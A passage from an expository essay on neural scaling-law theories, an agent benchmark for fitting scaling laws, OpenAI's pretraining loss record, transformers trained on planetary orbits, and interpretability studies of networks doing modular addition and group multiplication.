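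This theory predicts a larger exponent for simpler data, meaning data with a lower intrinsic dimension d. Sharma and Kaplan tested it by training networks to imitate other networks, which let them set d themselves, and the exponents changed as predicted. The theory is harder to check for language, where Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 for model size would require a d of about 53 and Hoffmann's 0.34 would require a d of about 12.

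Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. If the nth most common skill is needed with frequency proportional to n^(−(1+α)), the skills left unlearned after the first n contribute a loss proportional to n^(−α). If each skill also takes a fixed number of parameters, the loss falls as N^(−α), where N is the total number of parameters. The average loss would then fall smoothly even though the loss on particular tokens drops suddenly each time the network learns a skill.

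The skills theory also relates the exponents α and β. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of examples, D tokens are enough to learn a number of skills proportional to D^(1/(1+α)), so β should be α/(1 + α). Hoffmann's α of 0.34 gives 0.25, close to his fitted β of 0.28. With Besiroglu's constants, the theory gives a β of 0.26, but the fitted value is 0.37. Correcting Hoffmann's arithmetic thus removed some apparent support for the simplest version of the theory.

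The third theory, from Liu, Liu and Gore in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), is based on how a network stores information. A network represents each feature of its input, such as "this is a verb", as a direction in a space with m dimensions, where m is the network's width. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, so if there are more than m features, some must overlap. This is called superposition, and it makes features interfere slightly with one another. For random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m, so the loss from interference should halve when the width doubles.

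Liu and colleagues varied the amount of superposition in a small artificial network by changing a training setting that keeps parameters small. With little superposition, the loss followed a power law only if the features' frequencies did. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the network's width, for many different patterns of frequencies. In several families of openly available language models, it fell as about m^(−0.9). If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters N grows as m³, so the theory predicts that the loss falls as N^(−1/3), which is close to Hoffmann's exponent.

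The formula itself depends only on the total number of parameters, but the superposition theory implies that their placement also matters, since extra layers without extra width would not reduce the interference. The theory also predicts that the power law should end once a network is wide enough to give every feature its own direction. Although it explains only the term with N, this theory has the best evidence of the three for language models, because Liu and colleagues both changed the proposed cause in an artificial network and measured its predicted effect in real ones.

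Each theory may also be partly right. They all address the exponents, and none calculates the coefficients A or B from other measurements, whereas Bohr did calculate Rydberg's constant that way.

### Agents that choose their own experiments

AI agents, language models that can write and run programs, now search for scaling laws. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight agent systems on 30 tasks built from records of real training runs. Each agent had to submit a formula to predict the results of larger runs that were hidden from it. In the passive setting, it received the results of all the smaller runs. In the active setting, it started with only a list of those runs and how much choosing each would count against it, usually the computation the run had taken. It chose some runs, saw their results, and then decided whether to choose more or stop.

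The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average of the hidden results, and negative for anything worse. Each system tried every task three times in each setting.

| System | Median R², all data supplied | Median R², agent buys data | Median share of total cost spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.751 | 0.570 | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.742 | 0.555 | 17.8% |
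| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.728 | 0.540 | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.728 | 0.514 | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 0.746 | 0.398 | 5.4% |
| Hy4-Preview | 0.737 | 0.350 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.753 | 0.255 | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.723 | 0.235 | 17.6% |

The systems performed almost equally when they were given all the data, but differed widely when they had to buy it. Much of the drop came from failures, as the share of attempts that scored zero or less, or produced no score, rose from 11.4 to 31.7 percent. Agents that bought every run did about as well as agents that received them all, so buying data in stages was not itself the difficulty. The other agents did worse because of the runs they didn't buy.

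One task involved 22 groups of image-recognition networks. DeepSeek V4 Pro obtained all eight runs in each of four groups whose runs used little of its budget, chose an exponent of 0.05, and used it for every group. In 14 of the groups it had obtained only two runs, with 1.28 million and 3.07 million training samples, while the hidden runs went up to 3.07 billion. A curve with any exponent can fit two points exactly if its floor and other constant are free, so two runs could not determine the right exponent. For every 0.01 that the error fell between those two runs, an exponent of 0.05 predicts a total fall of 0.075 from the smaller one to the largest hidden run, while an exponent of 0.5 predicts 0.028. The formula scored −10.8, and those 14 groups produced 96 percent of its squared error.

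Training runs that use little compute tend to be close together in scale, so adding more of them often does not improve predictions. Meng and colleagues showed this by fitting one standard power law to runs chosen by fixed rules. With a budget of 2 percent of the total compute, choosing the runs that used the least compute in every group gave a median R² of −1.46. Choosing runs from across each group's compute range gave −0.005, which is much less wrong but still useless for prediction.

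Spending more did not reliably improve scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest using 4 percent of the total cost, while GPT-5.6 Sol used nearly nine times that share and scored slightly lower. A formula can also fail badly when the data lack even one combination of settings. In a task about learning rates and batch sizes (how many examples the network processes between updates to its weights), Hy4-Preview bought 51 results but none for two of the combinations in the hidden test, and it scored −83.3.

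Meng and colleagues started with 60 suitable tasks and kept the 30 on which the standard power law had an R² of at most 0.8, so these scores do not measure how well scaling laws work in general. Many of the 30 tasks concern scores on tests such as multiple-choice questions, which can change less smoothly than the loss. Results also varied a lot between attempts, so small differences in the table mean little. The study did not include human researchers for comparison.

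### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of learning from text. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

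Cotra and Denain (2026), working with Tom Cunningham at the evaluation organisation METR, fitted two joined straight lines to the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Two joined lines have four adjustable constants, which is a lot for 13 models, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the change is visible without the fitted lines. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that the sharp fall began with GPT-5.3.

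OpenAI's yearly improvements got larger, which at first seems to contradict the scaling laws. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the laws predict that the loss above the floor shrinks by the same proportion every year, so each improvement should be smaller than the last.

But the laws relate loss to size, data and computation, and OpenAI's chart relates it to the date. Raschka wrote that he would still like to see it redrawn with training computation along the bottom. Without that, and without knowing the floor for this sample of code, nobody can say what the laws predict. With Besiroglu's exponents, the loss above the floor falls as the 0.18 power of well-divided computation. A fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take about 13 times the computation if the floor were 0.5, and about 41 times if it were 0.6. (Those exponents come from ordinary text, so they may not apply to code.)

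The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that publicly known events largely explain the break. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and quickly used computing power it had been unable to use. This is plausible, and it requires a sudden change only in OpenAI's inputs to the scaling laws, not in the laws themselves.

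The measurements might also be flawed. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the record does not correct for the new tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) that OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the same model can have a higher loss per token. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the switch could have hidden earlier progress, but it could hardly have caused the fall in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the whole curve was an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

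A scaling law also assumes that the network design, training method, mix of training text, tokenizer and test stay the same. OpenAI changed several of these over the four years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han estimated how much such changes matter by training small models with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data helped as much as 12 times more computation, and better models helped as much as 3.7 times more. Patel and Han compared the models on test questions instead of loss because the models had learned from different data.

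The record is not evidence for or against the scaling laws. A fair test would be to train models of several sizes by one method, fit a formula to the small ones and use it to predict the performance of the largest, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A failed prediction would show that the law does not hold for that method.

Each new method may need its own exponents as well as its own constants, whereas in Kepler's third law only the constant changes with the central body. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. In an example with invented numbers, using one method is equivalent to having 1.1 times the computation at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times at 10²⁵. A company that tried it only in small runs might reasonably discard it.

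## Networks trained on planetary orbits, 2022 to 2026

Since 2022 several groups have trained networks to predict planetary orbits and tried to determine whether the networks calculate the force on each planet, as Newton's theory does, or only continue the shape of each orbit, as Kepler's ellipses allow. The two methods can predict equally well, so accurate predictions do not show which one a network uses. Orbits suit this test because the right law is already known.

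### Newton's laws of motion built in

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a network on 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They had positions for every half hour from 1980 to 2013, and used the first 30 years for training and the last three for checking.

The graph network treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every link, a small neural network takes the separation between the two bodies and one adjustable number for each body, and outputs a vector. The program adds up the vectors for each body and divides the sum by that body's number to get its acceleration. Training adjusts the small network and the numbers until the accelerations match the data.

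This design builds in much of the physics. Dividing by the body's number applies Newton's second law, which makes the number a mass and the arrow a force. The arrows on the two bodies in a pair are always equal and opposite, as his third law requires. Lemos and colleagues also rotated the whole system at random during training, so that no direction was special, and expressed distances and forces as logarithms, which turn any power law into a straight line. The network still had to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance.

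They then ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the small network. The search tried over 100 million formulas built from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored each on how much accuracy it gained for its extra length. The winner was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r**/r³

where **r** is the arrow from one body to the other and r is its length. This is Newton's inverse-square law, since **r**/r³ has length 1/r².

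The formula predicted orbits better than the network it came from, whose predictions drifted within months. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1 to 1.6 percent. The predicted orbits were then as accurate as those from Newton's law with the true masses. This is good evidence that the formula describes something the network uses, because every prediction passes through the part that the formula replaced.

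The study by Lemos and colleagues is weaker evidence that a machine can discover gravity. They say plainly that they needed to assume Newton's laws of motion, and with those laws, the inverse-square law follows from Kepler's third law in a few lines. The data also already contained the answer, because they came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which calculates positions from a model of gravity fitted to observations.

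Later work has taken the same approach to harder forces. *Recovering Irreducible Three-Body Interactions with Lagrangian Neural Networks* (2026) deals with a force among three bodies that cannot be split into forces between pairs. In one test, two separate runs recovered the right form, plus small extra terms. They gave 3.02 and 3.01 for a constant whose true value is 3. In some other variants, only one of two searches found the right form.

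### A transformer without built-in physics

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with 109 million parameters and no built-in physics. They simulated 10 million solar systems, wrote each one as a sequence of positions, and trained the network to predict the next position. The training data came to 20 billion tokens. Each coordinate was assigned to one of 7,000 bins, each about 0.014 AU wide.

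On solar systems it had not seen, the network's R² was above 0.9999. That alone is not very impressive, because planets move so little between observations that assuming they have not moved gives an R² of about 0.998, based on the errors that Vafa and colleagues report. But the network's squared error was some 6,000 times smaller than that assumption's, and still about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

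To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics, the researchers looked at how it learned new tasks. This tested its inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to fill in missing data in one way rather than another. Someone who knew Newton's mechanics and saw a few values of an unfamiliar quantity would guess that it depended on masses, positions and velocities. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, one of the researchers says a model that had learned something about the world should be able to adapt in this way.

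They call their test an inductive bias probe, but unlike ordinary probes, it does not read a network's internal activations.

1. Choose the quantities that determine a planet's motion in Newton's mechanics, which are the masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. Together they make up the state.
2. Invent 100 new quantities, each a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state. Calculate each one for 100 examples, which gives 100 small datasets.
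3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, meaning train it further so that it predicts the new quantity.
4. Have all 100 copies make predictions for the same new orbits. For each pair of orbits, average the squared difference between the two predictions over all the copies.
5. Do the same with a comparison model that receives the true state directly, and see whether the two sets of averages agree.

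The network often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar states. If it had extrapolated from the state, most copies would have given similar predictions for orbits in similar states but not for orbits in different ones.

The same paper's work on the board game Othello suggests that a network may instead learn little more than its original task requires. Vafa and colleagues took networks trained to predict the next move and fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the boards they produced allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones.

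Predicting the simulated planets' orbits did not require knowledge of forces either. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pulls on one another, so every planet followed an exact Kepler ellipse and the 20 billion tokens contained no evidence for Newton's account over Kepler's.

### Five formulas from one network

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force, using 9,000 simulated pairs of a star and a planet. They took five random samples of 1,000 predictions each and ran symbolic regression on every sample. The search could use addition, multiplication, inverses, exponentials, sines and cosines, and Newton's law fits easily within the length it allowed. It returned five different formulas. The first two were

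F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂)

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's and r is the distance between them.

Neither formula resembles the law of gravity. For a star like the Sun, the last factor in the first formula rises from 0.5 to 0.91 between 1 and 10 AU, while the true force falls to a hundredth of its value. The second formula does not contain the distance r. The simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so 2.19 m₁, with m₁ in solar masses, is always close to zero, and the whole expression is effectively constant, varying by less than four parts in a million. Only two of the five formulas contain r, the only quantity in Newton's law that changes along an orbit.

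The comparison model estimated each force from the two most similar states whose forces it already had. The same search, applied to its predictions, returned Newton's law for all five samples. This shows that the search could find the law when the predictions followed it. The comparison model had an easier task than the network, because it received the masses and distances directly, while the network had to work them out from positions.

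Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network with fixed parameters, so it applied the same calculation throughout, and five incompatible formulas cannot all describe it. Each formula is a short description of 1,000 outputs. A search that must return a formula will return its best candidate even when no short formula in m₁, m₂ and r fits well, and the best candidate then depends on the sample.

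It is therefore a warning sign when a formula changes from sample to sample, and this is easy to check. Kepler's exponent and Rydberg's constant stayed the same in new cases, while Desmond's searches found different best formulas on different data. But a stable formula can still be wrong. Balmer's mistaken general formula would have come out the same on any sample of the lines he knew.

Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier case, in which every system had two bodies of similar mass. The search then gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ. This force does weaken with distance, but it falls by a factor of 22,000 between 10 and 20 AU, while gravity falls by a factor of 4.

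### Whether fine-tuning erased the physics

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test damaged what it was meant to measure. Fine-tuning changes a network's parameters, so it can destroy information stored in them. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared several ways of getting the force from the network, using 50 test sets outside the range of the training data.

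| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the network's internal activations, so it can do little to compute the force itself. Comparison with a probe on the raw positions shows that the network had done part of that computation. After fine-tuning, speed and distance were harder to read from the network, while mass was as easy as before.

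Internò and colleagues blame narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That explanation fits one of the original tests, which used only the planets of our Solar System, but it fits the five formulas less well, because Vafa and colleagues say they drew star masses between 0.5 and 5 times the Sun's for that experiment.

They also ran symbolic regression on the linear probe's output and got 1/r² plus a remainder that depends on r and m₂. Any formula can be written as 1/r² plus a remainder, so this result means little unless the remainder is small. They report that the remainder vanishes and that the formula predicts well on the test sets, but they still call the formula an approximation.

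Fine-tuning can also add information that the original network had not learned. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova poorly. No linear probe on these networks reached a correlation above about 0.2 with the gas's energy, but full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71. A fine-tuned network's success or failure therefore does not reliably show what the original network had learned.

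This result weakens the claim that the orbit network had no trace of Newtonian forces, but it does not show that the network used them. One reason Vafa and colleagues had given for testing behaviour was that many quantities may be readable from a network's activations, and a probe cannot show which ones the network relies on. Both results can be right, because the force may be roughly readable from the network even if the network does not use it when learning something new.

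### Two past positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's design, starting with the bins. A transformer starts with a random list of numbers for each bin, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. In the network that Vafa's team had released, the best linear estimate of a bin's position had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

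In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found a scaling law for this problem:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33/D^1.15

V is the number of bins and D the number of training tokens. The formula fitted very well for up to 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it would give about one ten-millionth, while the released network's figure was 0.14. This is not a fair test of the formula, because planets are not simple waves, but Liu and colleagues' own larger runs also improved much more slowly as the data grew.

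They therefore gave the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and found that bins worked better. A network that predicts many steps ahead has to use its own slightly wrong predictions as input, and the errors can grow until the predicted planet falls into the Sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every amount of data they tried.

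Finally, they varied the context length, the number of past positions the network can use. They trained linear probes to read either the force or the size and shape of the ellipse.

| Past positions | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

In between, the change was gradual, with the ellipse becoming easier to read and the force harder as the context grew.

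The mathematics of orbits makes this result plausible. If a planet was at **r**₋ one step ago and is at **r**₀ now, then for a short step Δt its next position is approximately

**r**₊ = 2**r**₀ − **r**₋ + (Δt)² × acceleration

The first two terms continue in a straight line, and the last bends the path towards the Sun. A network with only two positions needs something like that last term. With more positions there is another way. Every point on an ellipse with the Sun at one focus satisfies

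r = p − qx − sy

where x and y are the planet's coordinates, r is its distance from the Sun, and p, q and s are constants. Three exact positions determine the constants, and further positions help to average out noise.

The network with 100 past positions also predicted better over long periods, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its resistance to noise. Choosing the more accurate network would therefore have meant choosing the one that resembles Kepler's account over the one with a short context, in which the force was easier to read.

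How much physics Liu and colleagues supplied is partly a matter of opinion. *From Kepler to Newton* calls its assumptions simple and general in its conference abstract, and says the law cannot be learned without them. These assumptions are certainly weaker than those of Lemos and colleagues. But Liu and colleagues chose two positions because Newton's equation needs exactly two. And Internò and colleagues could read the force, though less precisely, from a network trained without any of these changes.

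In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that several models of the world can work equally well when the task is narrow. Training on more varied motion should distinguish them, because Newton's laws can describe chaotic systems, while ellipses cannot. This is right, and Liu's own simulations were even narrower than Vafa's. Each had one planet and a fixed star whose mass was always the same. The force then depends only on the planet's position, so these experiments could not show whether a network had learned how gravity depends on mass.

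### Reading a force and using it

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence comes from probes, which show that a quantity can be read from a network but not whether the network uses it. A direct test would alter the activations that encode the force and check whether the predicted path changes as expected. Another would give the planet a sudden push. A network that fits one ellipse to 100 positions should make wrong predictions until the positions from before the push have dropped out of its context.

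Researchers have also run tests of the first kind on other networks that model physical systems. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) examines a video-generating network and finds that probes read physical information best from its middle layers, but that disturbing earlier layers had more effect on how objects moved. *Physics Steering* (2025) reports that adding activation patterns for a physical concept to a network trained on physics simulations changes what it simulates. IAIFI, a research institute for AI and physics, describes a study of a transformer trained on oscillators. The study sets four criteria for saying what a network computes, two based on correlation and two on causation.

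The latest work on orbits reuses Vafa's design, with 7,000 bins and about 109 million parameters. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained one version to predict the planet's next position and its angular momentum, which stays constant along a real orbit. Other versions used positions relative to the star, and one of those had an added component that calculates with the distances and relative motion between the bodies. Each version was given 32 positions and predicted the next 128.

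| Version | Squared error in position (AU²) | Drift in angular momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Plain, also trained on angular momentum | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Relative positions | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Relative positions and added component | 0.06 | 0.61 |

The version that predicted positions most accurately conserved angular momentum less well than two of the others. It is unclear how much the physics in the extra training helped. As a control, Christou and colleagues trained networks on a quantity that is not conserved. Those networks did far worse on average, but the ones trained on angular momentum did better in only three of the five matched comparisons.

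They also fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit and measured how closely the directions of its predicted forces matched the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Gravity pulls a planet straight towards its star, so the correct direction depends only on the two bodies' positions. The plain network scored 0.34, and the best version, which used relative positions and an additional training target, scored 0.54. For a single force, a score of 0.54 would mean an error of about 57 degrees.

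## Rival short descriptions of networks that do arithmetic, 2023 to 2026

The orbit experiments left it unclear how the networks made their predictions. Small networks that do arithmetic are easier to study because researchers can test every possible input and know the right answer to each. Even so, research teams have explained the same kinds of network with different short descriptions that each fitted well.

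### Adding on a circle

In modular addition, the sum of a and b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p, so 8 + 6 is 2 mod 12, as on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add mod 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it only memorised those pairs, but after about 10,000 passes through the data it began to get the others right too.

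According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places each number on a circle. The number a goes to the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network then combines the two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

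cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

and picks the answer with the highest score. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. The angle here is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Since 113 is prime and k is smaller than 113, that is a whole number only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means that c is the right answer.

With one frequency, the right answer wins only narrowly, because the runner-up scores 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap. A smaller case shows how. For 5 + 4 mod 7, the right answer is 2, and the scores are:

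| c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The wrong answers that do well at one frequency do badly at the other, so the lead grows from 0.38 to 1.60.

The formula uses five frequencies and five weights to account for 95 percent of the variance in the network's scores, which number 113 for each pair of numbers and about 1.4 million in all. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

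Inside the network, the table that turns numbers into lists of values used only six of the 56 possible frequencies to any appreciable extent, and later layers used five of those. A single frequency accounted for most of the activity in 433 of the network's 512 neurons, each of which adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. The final layer reads ten combinations of neurons, two for each frequency w. In each combination, cos(w(a + b)) or sin(w(a + b)) accounted for 93 to 98 percent of the variance.

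The last test was ablation, removing part of a network's calculation to see what it contributes. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70 percent. When the researchers blocked the ten combinations of neurons, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from random guessing.

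This is strong evidence that the network adds angles on circles. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) later found that a different kind of network, which generates its answer as an image, also combines periodic features using trigonometric identities.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this procedure the clock and found a rival to it. They trained two one-layer transformers to add mod 59. One was standard. In the other, they fixed the attention, which sets how much weight each input gets, so that both numbers always had equal weight. Both learned to add correctly.

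The clock has to multiply values that depend on a by values that depend on b, and attention can do that. Without adjustable attention, the second network found a way that needs only addition and absolute values. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The part in the second bracket is a direction from the centre of the circle, and it depends only on a + b. The factor in front sets how far the midpoint is from the centre. The network then roughly doubles the angle, using the fact that |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Zhong and colleagues named this procedure the pizza, because it works inside the circle and the midpoints for each answer lie in a pair of opposite slices. The two procedures give an answer c these scores:

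Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor does not contain c, so it changes the size of the scores but not which answer scores highest, unless it is zero. On a 12-hour dial, 3 + 5 and 1 + 7 both make 8, and the clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases. In the pizza, the factor is cos 30°, or 0.87, for 3 + 5, but cos 90°, or 0, for 1 + 7. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the dial. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is 10. A pizza therefore needs several circles with different frequencies, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

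The extra factor makes the two procedures easy to tell apart. When the researchers isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula accounted for 99.2 percent of the variance in its scores and the clock formula for 75 percent. Without a rival to compare it with, 75 percent might have looked like reasonable support for the clock. Three other measurements also distinguished the networks:

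| Measurement | Fixed attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a and nudging b (1 if identical) | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Spread of the right answer's score among pairs with the same a − b, relative to its overall spread | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with the six main components of the number table | 91.4% | 100% |

The first row follows from the arithmetic. The pizza formula adds the two positions first, so a small change to either has the same effect, while in the clock formula the effect of changing one position depends on the other. The most direct test was an intervention that left only one circle. The network with fixed attention then got every sum wrong at certain values of a − b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the standard network's accuracy did not depend on a − b.

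The same reasoning applies to the network that adds mod 113. If that network were an exact pizza, cos(w(a + b)) would account for 8/π², or 81 percent, of the variance in the combinations that the final layer reads. The measured share is 93 to 98 percent, which is closer to what a clock would give.

Distinguishing Balmer's general formula from Rydberg's required new spectral lines. The networks' existing outputs were enough to distinguish the clock and pizza formulas, because the two formulas give scores of different sizes even when they agree on the answer.

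Neither formula is complete. The clock network's scores for right answers varied with a + b when one circle was isolated, which the clock formula does not predict. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the last step of the calculation is imperfect. They trained many networks with attention partly fixed, and the networks changed fairly sharply from pizzas to clocks as attention became more adjustable. Wider networks needed more adjustable attention to become clocks. But only 34 percent of the one-layer networks, and 6 to 12 percent of deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles by the study's strict measure. Some of the others arranged them in lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks add.

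### Shuffling cups

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of operations in which each can be undone and doing any two in turn is equivalent to a single operation in the set. The ways to shuffle a row of cups form another group. Three cups have six possible shuffles, counting the one that changes nothing, and five cups have 120. Researchers trained networks, given two shuffles, to output the single shuffle that has the same effect.

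In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) explained these networks with representation theory, which describes the members of a group as matrices (square tables of numbers). If the three cups stand at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, described by a 2 × 2 matrix. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for doing one shuffle after the other. To check a possible answer c, one multiplies this product by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The right answer leaves the triangle where it started and scores 2. A wrong answer leaves it reflected, which scores 0, or turned by a third of a circle, which scores −1.

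For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the same calculation gives 2cos(w(a + b − c)). So this account includes the earlier formula as a special case.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and concluded that the networks instead sort shuffles into sets called cosets. With three cups, shuffles can be grouped by where they send the cup in position 1, which gives three sets of two. They can also be grouped by the starting position of the cup that ends up in position 3.

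Suppose the first shuffle sends the cup in position 1 to position x, and the second sends the cup in position y to position 3. Together they send cup 1 to position 3 exactly when x = y. A neuron can check this by addition:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added for x | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| Value added for y | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The total is zero only when x = y. If it is positive, the neuron fires and counts against every answer that sends cup 1 to position 3. A second neuron with the signs reversed covers negative totals. Checking all nine combinations of starting and finishing positions identifies the shuffle without multiplying any matrices.

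Both teams had good evidence for their descriptions in the five-cup case. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two of the group's representations accounted for 85 percent of the variance in the scores and almost all of the variance in the tables for the inputs. The researchers could also read the product of the two matrices from the neurons. The product accounted for only 11 percent of the variance in the largest group of neurons, but removing it raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55.

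Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five cups and 100 on shuffles of six. For over 99 percent of the neurons, they found a way to sort the shuffles into cosets within which the neuron's input varied less. For most neurons, the variance within cosets was less than a millionth of the total. The shuffles of five cups have 156 subgroups from which to form cosets, which gave the researchers some freedom to choose, but far too little to produce such close fits. In 126 of the 128 five-cup networks, removing the neurons that did not fit left accuracy unchanged.

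"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, except in the simple representation that records whether a shuffle is odd or even. It also argued that most of the evidence for representations fits cosets equally well. For example, the number of cosets that two shuffles share rises and falls with the diagonal sum of the representation's matrix, so a network that counts shared cosets would produce much the same scores.

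They then tested their account by changing the networks in several ways, and each change had the effect they expected. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, made the same changes to networks that add mod 53. Because 53 is prime, those numbers cannot be divided into cosets in any useful way, so the coset account cannot be true of these networks. The effects were nevertheless in the same direction:

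| Change | Accuracy on five cups | Accuracy mod 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the tables for the first and second inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one input's values | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Make neurons output absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |

The absolute-value change had seemed especially strong evidence because it also lowered the loss, which the representation account does not predict. Wu and colleagues give a simpler explanation for the lower loss. A neuron's output is half its summed input plus half the absolute value of that input. The first terms cancel when the network adds up its neurons' outputs, so switching to absolute values roughly doubles all the scores. This makes a network that is usually right more confident, which lowers the loss.

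The comparison with mod 53 is a null model for the interventions. It shows that passing these tests was weak evidence for the coset account, which could still be correct.

### Proving accuracy from an explanation

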